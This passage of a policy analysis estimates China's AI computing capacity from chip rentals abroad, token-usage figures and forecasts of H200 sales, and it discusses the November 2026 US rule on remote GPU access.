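After removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business: about 16 million

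After removing the computing power that American AI labs use: about 11 million

After a further adjustment for unidentified buyers: about 9 million

The 9 million figure is the amount that anyone in the world could rent, and many other companies rent from the same suppliers. King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000. That is about a third below ChinaTalk's median and inside its interval, so the two studies' estimates are much closer than King's full range suggests.

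King calculates that even a modest share of American cloud computing could add over 60 per cent to China's total. That percentage fits a starting stock of about 1.1 million H100e, roughly the amount without smuggled chips. But adding 670,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China would be an increase of 37 per cent, and adding ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 would be an increase of 56 per cent.

Measured in H100-equivalents, rented chips are the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources. If they are all B200s, their memory bandwidth totals about 3.3 million TB/s, little more than half that of the legal H20s. But newer chips are far better at serving large models and AI agents. If all the rented chips were Blackwells that performed as well as B300s, they would equal about 217,000 GB300s on Epoch AI's index of inference performance, at least seven times the equivalent figure for the whole H20 stock.

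How useful this capacity is to Chinese companies depends on the task. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data long distances probably rules out large training runs. The delay would be a problem if a company split one run between Malaysia and China, but not if all the chips were in Malaysia. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggests that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. If so, rented chips are best suited to serving customers outside China and to training on data that companies can legally export.

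### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on 15 November to stop companies from using rentals to get around restrictions on shipping chips, and it took effect four days later. A seller now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

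Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 50 times the threshold.

The threshold also applies to linked data centres that share work as a single system, so a cloud company can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. To stay below the threshold, cloud companies would have to spread the 1,026,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate over more than 1,300 unconnected sites. The rule also covers chips that an operator first used for other customers and later makes available to Chinese ones.

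Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies can continue after 19 November, but they have to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Operators that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest for cloud companies that plan to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems (the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user), which could matter to ByteDance.

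The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. This should slow the growth of rental capacity even where the operator has not yet signed a Chinese customer.

Some suppliers have already pulled back. According to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Nvidia had set a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers at its overseas cloud partners before the rule appeared. It has since reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

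SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price of Tencent's deal, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e. Much of this may be planned capacity, so it would be wrong to subtract it from ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies were already renting.

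If the US government refused licences for all large rentals and operators complied, China would lose access to most of the 1,026,000 H100e, over a third of ChinaTalk's total. Rentals below the threshold would remain legal. They suit inference better than training, which may be one reason why SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run inference overseas. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, so they may keep some access that way.

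## What the workloads show about capacity to serve frontier models

A second estimate supports ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) less than it seems to, because it allows for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk made this estimate by adding up the computing that China's AI services use and then allowing for idle chips. The result nearly matched the count, and ChinaTalk's two writers exchanged results only after both had finished. But with a single allowance for idle chips, the second estimate is about half as large.

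### How ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million

ChinaTalk estimates that inference in China keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item, at 50,000 H100e, is businesses that send requests to a model from their own software. ChinaTalk based this figure on American data. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Serving those minimums at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour would take about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then guessed how much demand other American companies serve and set China's business demand at 40 per cent of the US total.

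The other items are mostly guesses too. ChinaTalk assigns 30,000 H100e to recommendation systems and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure it is least confident in.

ChinaTalk estimates that about 300 million casual users need only 1,000 H100e, assuming each uses 1,000 tokens a day. At the rate it applies to businesses, those 300 billion tokens a day would take about 15,600 H100e. The lower figure could still be right if casual users mostly get small models, and either figure is a small part of the 237,000 H100e.

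ChinaTalk based its training estimate on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says took 2.788 million H800 hours to train. ChinaTalk raised this figure by half because it suspects Chinese labs of understating how much compute they use. It then assumed a number of training runs for 20 labs and state bodies, allowed for failed experiments, and arrived at 298 million H100e-hours a year. A cluster that trains for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so this training requires 128,000 H100e.

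The rest is arithmetic:

Installed for inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000

Installed for inference and training: 431,000 + 128,000 = about 558,000 (before rounding)

All chips: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

At a given moment, 55 per cent is the share of installed inference chips processing requests, and 20 per cent is the share of all chips China has ever bought that are in use for any purpose. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible for the second rate, which gives a total of 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

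By ChinaTalk's own definition, the 20 per cent should apply to chips at work. The 558,000 already includes about 194,000 idle inference chips and a training cluster that stands idle for eight months of the year. Spread over a whole year, the 298 million hours of training would keep 34,000 H100e busy. This report's own check divides only the chips at work:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 1.4 million H100e

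The 10 to 30 per cent range now gives 0.9 to 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's supply count of 2.8 million is just above that range, but its count of 1.8 million for chips inside China is well within it. The original result would still follow if 20 per cent meant the share of chips in service, but four-fifths of China's chips would then be in transit, in reserve or waiting for a data centre. That is hard to believe when Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. The demand estimate therefore only weakly confirms the supply count.

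### How many tokens the H20s could serve

The same rates turn a chip count into tokens per day. The result for China's 1.5 million H20s depends on whether each one counts as 0.15 of an H100, its share of the arithmetic, or as a whole H100:

By arithmetic: 224,000 × 0.8 million × 24 hours × 0.55 = 2.4 trillion tokens a day

As one H100 each: 1.495 million × 0.8 million × 24 hours × 0.55 = 16 trillion tokens a day

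The ratios that operators measured with DeepSeek-R1 give 4 to 8 trillion.

All of these are tiny compared with China's reported usage, which exceeded 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Li (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*, gives about the same figure, up from 100 billion a day at the start of 2024. JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) attributes the figure to a report from CAICT, a government research academy, which found that daily volume had nearly quadrupled since December 2025.

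Other official figures are much lower. The head of the National Data Administration put the March figure at 140 trillion, as quoted in Liao's *MWC Shanghai 2026 Reveals China's AI Infrastructure Lead* (2026). Jiang's *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (2026) reports more than 140 trillion for that month. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, gives more than 175 trillion for June, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). A forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) works out to an average of 274 trillion a day for the year.

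The largest company figure comes from ByteDance. Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June.

| Count | Period | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | March 2026 | over 140 trillion |
| CCID | June 2026 | over 175 trillion |
| ByteDance, Doubao models only | June 2026 | over 180 trillion |
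| Forecast reported by China's state broadcaster | average for 2026 | 274 trillion |
| CAICT | June 2026 | about 500 trillion |

These counts can't all be measuring the same thing, because CCID's total for the whole country is below ByteDance's total for its own models. CCID may leave out the tokens that companies use in their own apps, as at least one other count seems to do. Securities Times puts all model use on China's public clouds in 2025 at 1,944 trillion tokens, or 5.3 trillion a day. Doubao alone was handling up to 18 trillion a day by the middle of that year, judging by its reported tenfold growth since.

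CAICT's figure for June would put China's token use above an outside estimate for all providers worldwide. Epoch AI cited that estimate in May 2026 as 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Either volumes rose very quickly in the spring or CAICT counts tokens that the world estimate leaves out.

### Why the volumes exceed the worked example

At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, serving 500 trillion tokens a day would require 26 million H100e running non-stop. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. Doubao's 180 trillion tokens alone would require 9.4 million. ChinaTalk's rate must therefore be far too low for most of these tokens, even if the totals are somewhat inflated.

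ChinaTalk's rate equals 222 tokens per second, but an H100 produced 2,790 output tokens per second in LMSYS's test of DeepSeek-R1. A rate that low might suit a much larger model, or one that answers each user very quickly. Smaller models produce more tokens per second, and nobody has published how China's tokens divide between large and small models. Some of Doubao's growth came from video generation, so part of its total may not be text.

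Most of the tokens are also input, which takes less compute to process than output, and many come from the cache. ByteDance's prices suggest roughly how many. A million tokens on Doubao 2.1 Pro cost 6 yuan for new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. The average for coding and agent work is 1.96 yuan, according to Zhang in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*.

average price = cached share × 1.2 + new input share × 6 + output share × 30

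With no output, 84 per cent of the tokens would have to be cached input to bring the average price down to 1.96 yuan. Any output raises the average, so the cached share of input must be higher. If output is 1 per cent of tokens, 90 per cent of the input must be cached. Output can't exceed 2.6 per cent of tokens, even if all the input is cached. These figures apply only to coding and agents, and they hold only if the 1.96 yuan reflects list prices without discounts.

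The table gives the number of H20s that 500 trillion tokens a day would require at the speeds Ant Group measured for DeepSeek-R1, assuming 55 per cent utilisation.

| Workload | Input tokens per output token | Share of input cached | H20s required |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use, no caching | 8 | 0% | 6.2 million |
| General use, DeepSeek's cache rate | 8 | 56% | 3.6 million |
| Agents, as Doubao's prices imply | 99 | 90% | 650,000 |

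The same 500 trillion tokens would take four times China's stock of H20s in the first row and less than half that stock in the last. The last row's estimate is too low for real agents because their histories are much longer than the 4,096-token prompts in Ant's tests.

At the measured ratios, the 3.6 million H20s in the middle row are equivalent to about 0.9 to 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which includes Huawei's chips and chips rented abroad, would cover that. The reported volumes are therefore compatible with the chip counts, but the workload assumptions are too loose for this comparison to detect a chip count that is wrong by a factor of two.

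The growth in tokens is harder to explain with chips. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that the industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. Working back from that growth rate gives almost exactly the 788 exaflops reported for June 2025. That figure was in 16-bit numbers, so the new one probably is too, and would equal about 2.2 million H100e.

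The official figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 falls between the two. If it belongs to the same series, capacity grew by 37 per cent in the six months in which CAICT's token count nearly quadrupled. ChinaTalk's method keeps the number of tokens per chip fixed, so a fourfold rise in inference would have required more than nine million H100e by June, far more than China had.

Operators must have been getting more tokens from each chip, or counting more tokens that take little compute. Agents contribute to both, because most of their input comes from the cache. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) reports that better software also helps. A system called Mooncake handles 75 per cent more requests on the same hardware by running prefill and decode on separate chips. Ant already separated them in the tests behind the table, so this gain does not reduce the table's figures further.

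### Rationing, prices and spare capacity in 2026

Chinese AI companies said repeatedly in 2026 that they lacked enough chips to serve their users. In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers two days after demand surged for Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model. "Our GPUs are feeling it", the company wrote, as Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. It promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity.

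The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, drew complaints in October about smaller allowances. *KIMI之殇* (01Founder, 2026) describes a test in which one developer sent 49 requests through two accounts on the 699-yuan monthly plan. In this test, the old version of the plan allowed 1.94 times as much use as the new one. The test is too small to show what happened to subscribers in general.

DeepSeek began limiting its website and app on 15 November. Users could no longer continue a long conversation after 72 hours of inactivity, and the model would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. In the app, DeepSeek attributed both limits to a shortage of computing power, Caixin reports.

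Both limits reduce prefill, which is needed for a long new file and for a conversation that has dropped out of the cache. That would help an operator using H20s, which are short on computing power, but DeepSeek hasn't said which chips serve its app. The first limit would also free up storage.

These cases are good evidence that two leading labs ran short of capacity, but weaker evidence of a shortage across China. ByteDance, which owns far more chips, said in June that Doubao's growth showed no sign of slowing. Rationing also happens outside China. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

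Rising prices suggest that capacity is scarce, although some of the increase was probably recovery from a two-year price war. JRJ reports that the average price of Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, on CAICT's standardised measure. The average for typical foreign models was 117.8 yuan, almost nine times as high. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis in which restricted access to high-end chips is the biggest cost burden for China's AI data centres.

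Moonshot went against the trend and cut its per-token prices for software developers. The price of a million input tokens fell from 20 yuan on K3 to 13 yuan on K3.1 Pro, and the price of a million output tokens fell from 100 yuan to 68. This could mean that Moonshot had spare capacity, but the new model may just be cheaper to run. A company short of chips also has reason to prefer customers who pay for each token over subscribers who pay a flat fee.

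The speed of Chinese models is the best sign that the shortage was not general. They produced an average of 78 tokens per second for each user in August, twice the 2025 average, according to JRJ. Foreign models averaged 113. An operator very short of capacity would normally put more users on each chip and let everyone wait longer. Chinese operators appear to have protected speed for developers and limited other users instead. DeepSeek restricted an app that has no paid subscription, and some of the app's users wrote that they would gladly pay for one.

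There is little evidence of idle data centres. Xinhua gives a national utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent for computing facilities in June but does not define it. If it means the share of chips in use, it is slightly above ChinaTalk's range of 40 to 70 per cent for installed inference chips and far above the 20 per cent for the whole fleet. But it may only mean the share of rack space with equipment in it, in which case chips in those racks could still be idle. Epoch AI used a similar figure, 76 per cent, for how full the racks are around Huawei's Horinger site.

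### Where the shortage bites

Simple questions from large numbers of people take little capacity. ChinaTalk's 300 million casual users would account for 0.06 per cent of the 500 trillion tokens. Even at ChinaTalk's low rate, and with the H20s rated only by their arithmetic performance, the stock could serve eight times as many. A shortage of chips is unlikely to keep ordinary Chinese users from having a chatbot, though it may well determine how good the model is.

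Serving a very large model quickly is much harder. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored in 4-bit numbers, which is nearly all the memory of 16 H20s. An operator would need still more chips to leave room for conversations, and would have to connect them through slow links between servers. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and thousands of long conversations.

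Shen reports that many users found K3 slower than the best American models. Those complaints came during the launch rush, so the chips don't account for all of the slowness. In May, Epoch AI found that Moonshot's previous model ran at about 35 tokens per second, close to the speed of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models at the time. Ant's fastest service for DeepSeek-R1 on H20s delivers roughly 33. The August average of 78 tokens per second must therefore reflect smaller models, newer software or better chips.

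Long agent tasks strain capacity the most. Epoch AI calculated that the world's stock of Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000, a 40-fold drop with the same chips and model. China's older chips have less memory for long prompts.

Agents also use up a subscriber's allowance quickly. 01Founder writes that a complicated task can consume millions of tokens. If K3.1 Pro reads five million tokens without caching, the input alone costs 65 yuan at list prices. That is about a third of the price of the 199-yuan monthly plan, on which some users hit their limits after a few tasks. Epoch AI expects capacity for this kind of work to run short first everywhere, because demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It thinks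 everyday users will move to smaller models, while the largest models go to customers who can pay for them.

Training the next model uses a different part of the chip stock. ChinaTalk points out that it requires China's best chips, such as the H800s and smuggled Blackwells, and suggests that China may have plenty of computing for inference while still being short for training. It seems right about training, but the rationing since then makes it doubtful that Moonshot and DeepSeek have plenty for inference.

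Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). H20s are too slow at arithmetic to make up much of that loss, but they could take over inference from a lab's better chips, unless those chips are already being used for training.

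Releases show early signs of slowing. In August, industry representatives told Chinese media that the time between model updates had fallen from about three months to between four and six weeks, TechNode reports. By mid-November, Caixin reported that updates were slowing and that several labs were turning to office tools and other applications for growth. The August figure probably includes minor updates, so the two reports may not be comparable. Labs can also take longer for reasons unrelated to chips.

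## Forecasts of what further legal sales would add

Before Nvidia delivered any H200s to China, several analysts tried to estimate how much computing power such sales would add. Their forecasts and scenarios assumed that China would receive between about half a million and several million H200s in 2026. The mainland had legally received perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 by the time Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. US-approved H200s also sat in Hong Kong, unavailable to Moonshot and DeepSeek while the two companies were rationing their services.

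### How the scenario models work

IFP built the most detailed model in October 2025, when the US government was considering sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares how much new computing power the two countries would gain from chips made in 2026. It converts every chip into B300-equivalents, the B300 being Nvidia's best chip at the time, and then applies a simple ratio:

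US advantage = US companies' output × 0.75 ÷ (Chinese output + chips sold or smuggled to China)

The 0.75 is the share of American chips that stay in the United States, and the rest go to its partners. IFP expected US companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would therefore gain 31 times as much computing power as China.

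The number of chips that reach China is an assumption. IFP assumes that 4 per cent of US output is smuggled there, based on the CNAS estimate for 2024. That would give China 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than it is forecast to make itself, and would cut the US advantage from 31-fold to less than 12-fold. The most conservative export scenario assumes that China buys 26 per cent of the chips Nvidia planned to make, the same as China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls.

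IFP also runs each scenario twice, assuming first that Nvidia's suppliers make extra chips for China and then that every chip sold to China means one fewer for another customer. In the conservative scenario, the choice of assumption changes the US advantage only from 4.0 to 3.3 times. In the most aggressive one, where all the American chip companies sell to China, the United States leads by 1.6 times if supply can expand, but China leads by 1.1 times if it can't.

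### Why the number format changes the result

IFP adapted the model to the H200 in December. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China. The range comes from measuring the same chips on 8-bit and 4-bit calculations. A B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, while IFP assumes that Hoppers and Huawei's chips can't calculate in 4 bits.

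Both ratios can be reproduced by hand, although IFP may have calculated them differently. The October forecast rated a B300 by its total processing performance, which is 60,000 for 4-bit numbers and 40,000 for 8-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit rating raises China's 167,000 B300-equivalents to about 251,000.

At 8 bits: 5.17 million ÷ 251,000 = 21

At 4 bits: 5.17 million × (0.70 × 3 + 0.30) ÷ 251,000 = 49

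The 5.17 million is the three-quarters of US output that stays in the country. The 0.70 is the share of that output, mostly Nvidia's chips, that IFP expects to benefit from 4-bit arithmetic.

For H200 sales, IFP assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells but get 70 per cent as much 8-bit computing power. With no US limit on quantity, the US advantage would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.0 times at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times at 4 bits. (IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.) The smallest of these sales scenarios is about two million H200s, which would cost about $54 billion at the $27,000 per chip that IFP later reported as the price offered to China.

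The table adds two cases to IFP's own, calculated with the same formula on the assumption that supply can expand.

| Case | H200s sold | Smuggling included | US advantage at 8 bits | US advantage at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, no exports | 0 | no | 21 | 49 |
| High estimate of actual deliveries | 100,000 | no | 18 | 43 |
| Most the January 2026 rule could permit | 1 million | no | 8 | 19 |
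| IFP, smallest unrestricted sales | about 2 million | yes | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| IFP, largest unrestricted sales | – | yes | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Actual deliveries barely change the ratio. The smuggling that IFP assumes would add about seven times as much computing power as 100,000 H200s.

Epoch AI's later estimates of 2026 output are much higher than IFP's for both Nvidia and Huawei, but Nvidia's output in 8-bit terms is about 26 times Huawei's in both sets of estimates.

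IFP considers the 8-bit comparison more realistic for now. At the end of 2025 it knew of no leading developer training large models with Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. For inference, an H200 can store a model's parameters in 4 bits and calculate in 8, as Ant Group does on H20s. That saves as much memory traffic during decode as a Blackwell would, so Blackwell's 4-bit rating matters mainly for prefill.

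Neither rating includes the links between chips, and the scenarios leave out inference performance altogether. IFP considers inference separately, starting from Nvidia's claim that its GB200 is 30 times as fast as an H200. It divides the 30 by 2 because developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic fully, by 3.5 for better networking and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper:

30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) = 1.7

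The networking step assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in groups much larger than the usual eight. Industry experts told IFP that if they couldn't, the GB200 would deliver 2.5 to 5 times as much inference per dollar as the H200 on a typical large mixture-of-experts model. For AI agents, that range may understate the H200's disadvantage. Epoch AI's newer index rates a GB300 as equivalent to about 25 H100s, which leaves a tenfold advantage after the same price adjustment. The H200 has more memory than the H100, which would narrow the gap, but probably not close to parity.

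### What one million H200s would have added

To work out how many H200s the 50 per cent cap in the January 2026 rule would allow, IFP started from Epoch AI's count of Hopper sales and assumed that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 = about 787,500 H200s

The same method gives 29,600 of AMD's MI325X chips. IFP then raised the combined limit to as much as one million, because Epoch AI may have missed some sales and the US share may have been higher.

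IFP wrote that one million chips would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. That implies Chinese output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), close to a SemiAnalysis forecast for Huawei that IFP had cited earlier. Huawei has since found ways around the memory shortage on which that forecast was based, and Epoch AI now estimates its output at 880,000 H100e. One million H200s would provide about 1.1 times that computing power, and their 4.8 million TB/s of memory bandwidth would be about 1.2 times that of Huawei's 2026 chips.

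The fourfold figure therefore looks much too high. One million H200s would still have added more than half as much capacity as the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China at the end of 2025.

McGuire considered larger sales, of three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He concluded that the 2026 sales would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The January rule, issued a few weeks later, did not allow sales on that scale.

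### Grunewald's forecast

The IFP and McGuire scenarios assume that China buys a given number of chips. Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, instead forecast how many it would get. He expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% Huawei Ascends. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that had been made illegally abroad for Huawei.

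The table gives his forecast in H100e. The lower figure in each range counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s, based on 8-bit speed, and the higher figure counts it as 3.8, based on total processing performance. The last column combines estimates from earlier sections.

| Source | Share of forecast | Forecast (H100e) | Later estimate for 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | about 60% | 490,000 to 730,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
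| Huawei | about 25% | 200,000 to 300,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad | about 15% | 120,000 to 180,000 | 550,000 to 720,000 |
| Total | 100% | 810,000 to 1.2 million | 1.5 to 1.7 million |

Grunewald's forecast for the H200 was at least five times too high, and his forecast for Huawei was probably about three to four times too low. These errors largely cancelled out, so the combined total for legal H200s and Huawei's chips is 930,000 to 980,000 H100e, within the 690,000 to 1.03 million he expected.

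Whether the later overall total falls inside his interval depends on the smuggling estimate and on how many H100s he counted a B300 as. The smuggling estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's figure of $11 billion of trade and may be too high. If he counted a B300 as 3.8 H100s, his upper limit is about 2.3 million H100e, and the total is well within his interval. If he used 2.5, the limit is 1.5 million, and the total is at or above it.

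Grunewald left out rented chips because the Chinese companies using them don't own them. He thought one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in South-East Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, equal to more than three-quarters of the total he expected China to acquire.

### Why permission did not predict delivery

The forecasts assumed that sales depended mainly on the US decision, although imports also needed Beijing's permission. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because Beijing had not restricted them and no Chinese chip could compete. In October 2025, it had also predicted that China's limits on Nvidia's weaker chips would probably be short-lived or narrowed, because domestic chip output was far below demand.

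Beijing restricted the H200. According to Reuters, it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. The Information's July report that Beijing might permit fewer than 200,000 chips was a much better guide to deliveries than the cap in the US rule.

Price was not the main obstacle. By October sellers on the mainland were asking roughly four times the reported export price for H200s, so there was no lack of demand. The 25 per cent tariff that the US government charged on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way to China, may still have discouraged some buyers.

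Nvidia's own outlook was also wrong, but it was too low. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported in late August that the company had sent its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there that quarter. It may therefore leave China out of its forecasts more from caution than because it expects no sales. The November outlook deserves more weight because this time Kress also said that shipments had stopped.

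The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are now a better basis for a forecast than the cap, because they already exist and are close to their likely buyers. If Beijing let them all in and Nvidia completed the sales, they would add 600,000 H100e of arithmetic capacity and 2.9 million TB/s of memory bandwidth. Those additions equal a third of the arithmetic capacity and over a fifth of the bandwidth of the chips inside China at the end of 2025.

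### Whether legal sales add to China's capacity or displace Huawei's chips

These forecasts matter because the US government has to decide whether selling chips to China helps or harms the United States. IFP and McGuire argue that each legal chip adds to China's total, because Chinese companies already use every accelerator that domestic makers can supply. Nvidia and its supporters in the US government argue that legal sales take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers using American technology.

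The strongest evidence that further legal sales would add to China's capacity is that a memory shortage, rather than a lack of customers, limits Huawei's output. If a Chinese company bought an H200 instead of a Huawei Ascend, another buyer would take the Ascend, and China would have both chips. McGuire adds that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

One reply is that Huawei can increase its output. After legal imports nearly stopped in April 2025, Huawei's half-yearly shipments almost doubled within a year, according to IDC. Scarcity may also have let Huawei charge more and invest the profits in new production.

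The timing fits that reply, but the growth mostly had other causes. Huawei was still using up foreign memory and had found a way to build chips with slower Chinese memory. IFP argues that US sales would not slow this growth, because Beijing subsidises domestic chipmaking and treats self-sufficiency as a long-term goal. Extra revenue would also do little in the short term to help Chinese memory makers get the foreign equipment that export controls deny them.

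Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved the H200 partly because it was concerned that Huawei was becoming a real competitor to Nvidia.

This argument is strongest when applied to software, because developers write and tune their programs for the chips they have, and Huawei's software improves as more of them work on Ascends. Chinese labs have trained most of their models on American chips, but the engineering work for DeepSeek's planned 950DT site could make Ascends easier for other companies to use.

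IFP replies that Beijing has already pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei, even though the lab owned Nvidia Hopper chips and could rent Blackwells. As a result, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run. Access to Nvidia's chips did not prevent this switch, so selling more of them might not prevent others. But this is only one case, and the failed run also shows why labs with a free choice would stay with Nvidia.

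The commercial argument is weaker, at least in the short term. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue grew 110 per cent in a year, and only about 2 per cent of that revenue came from China in the latest quarter. Nvidia's supporters could answer that the Chinese market would be far larger without restrictions and that customers lost to Huawei may never return.

Both sides of the debate over further sales can cite Beijing's limits on purchases of Nvidia chips. If Beijing decides how many of these chips companies may buy, it can guarantee Huawei's sales whatever the US government allows. Its instruction to favour Chinese processors for inference protected the part of the market where Huawei most needed customers.

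But if Beijing expected imports only to add capacity, it would have little reason to keep out 600,000 chips during a shortage. Its refusal suggests that it thinks imports would hurt domestic chipmakers, even if only later. Beijing may also have worried that the US government would cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. McGuire explained the earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation fits the H200 less well, because the H200 is better than the H20, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells.

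IFP also argues that making new H200s for China reduces the supply of chips for other customers. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so when memory is scarce, 100,000 new H200s displace up to 75,000 B200s. The United States would then lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is an upper limit because it assumes that memory suppliers can't increase production. The argument doesn't apply to chips that Nvidia has already made, and IFP found only weak evidence that exporting those would leave US customers short.

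IFP notes that Chinese companies might stop renting American chips abroad if they could buy their own. The increase in chips inside China would then overstate how much computing power those companies gained. The US rule of November 2026 makes this switch more likely because it threatens much of the rented capacity.

Nvidia may now press its case less strongly. After Huang resigned in November, the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, saying "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Caixin describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China.

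For 2026, the evidence supports IFP and McGuire. Huawei could sell every chip it made, so additional H200s would mostly have increased China's total. Displacement will become more plausible if Chinese memory production grows in 2027 and 2028 and Huawei starts to have unsold chips. The software argument is harder to test because so few H200s arrived that developers never had to choose between a large legal supply of them and Huawei's chips.
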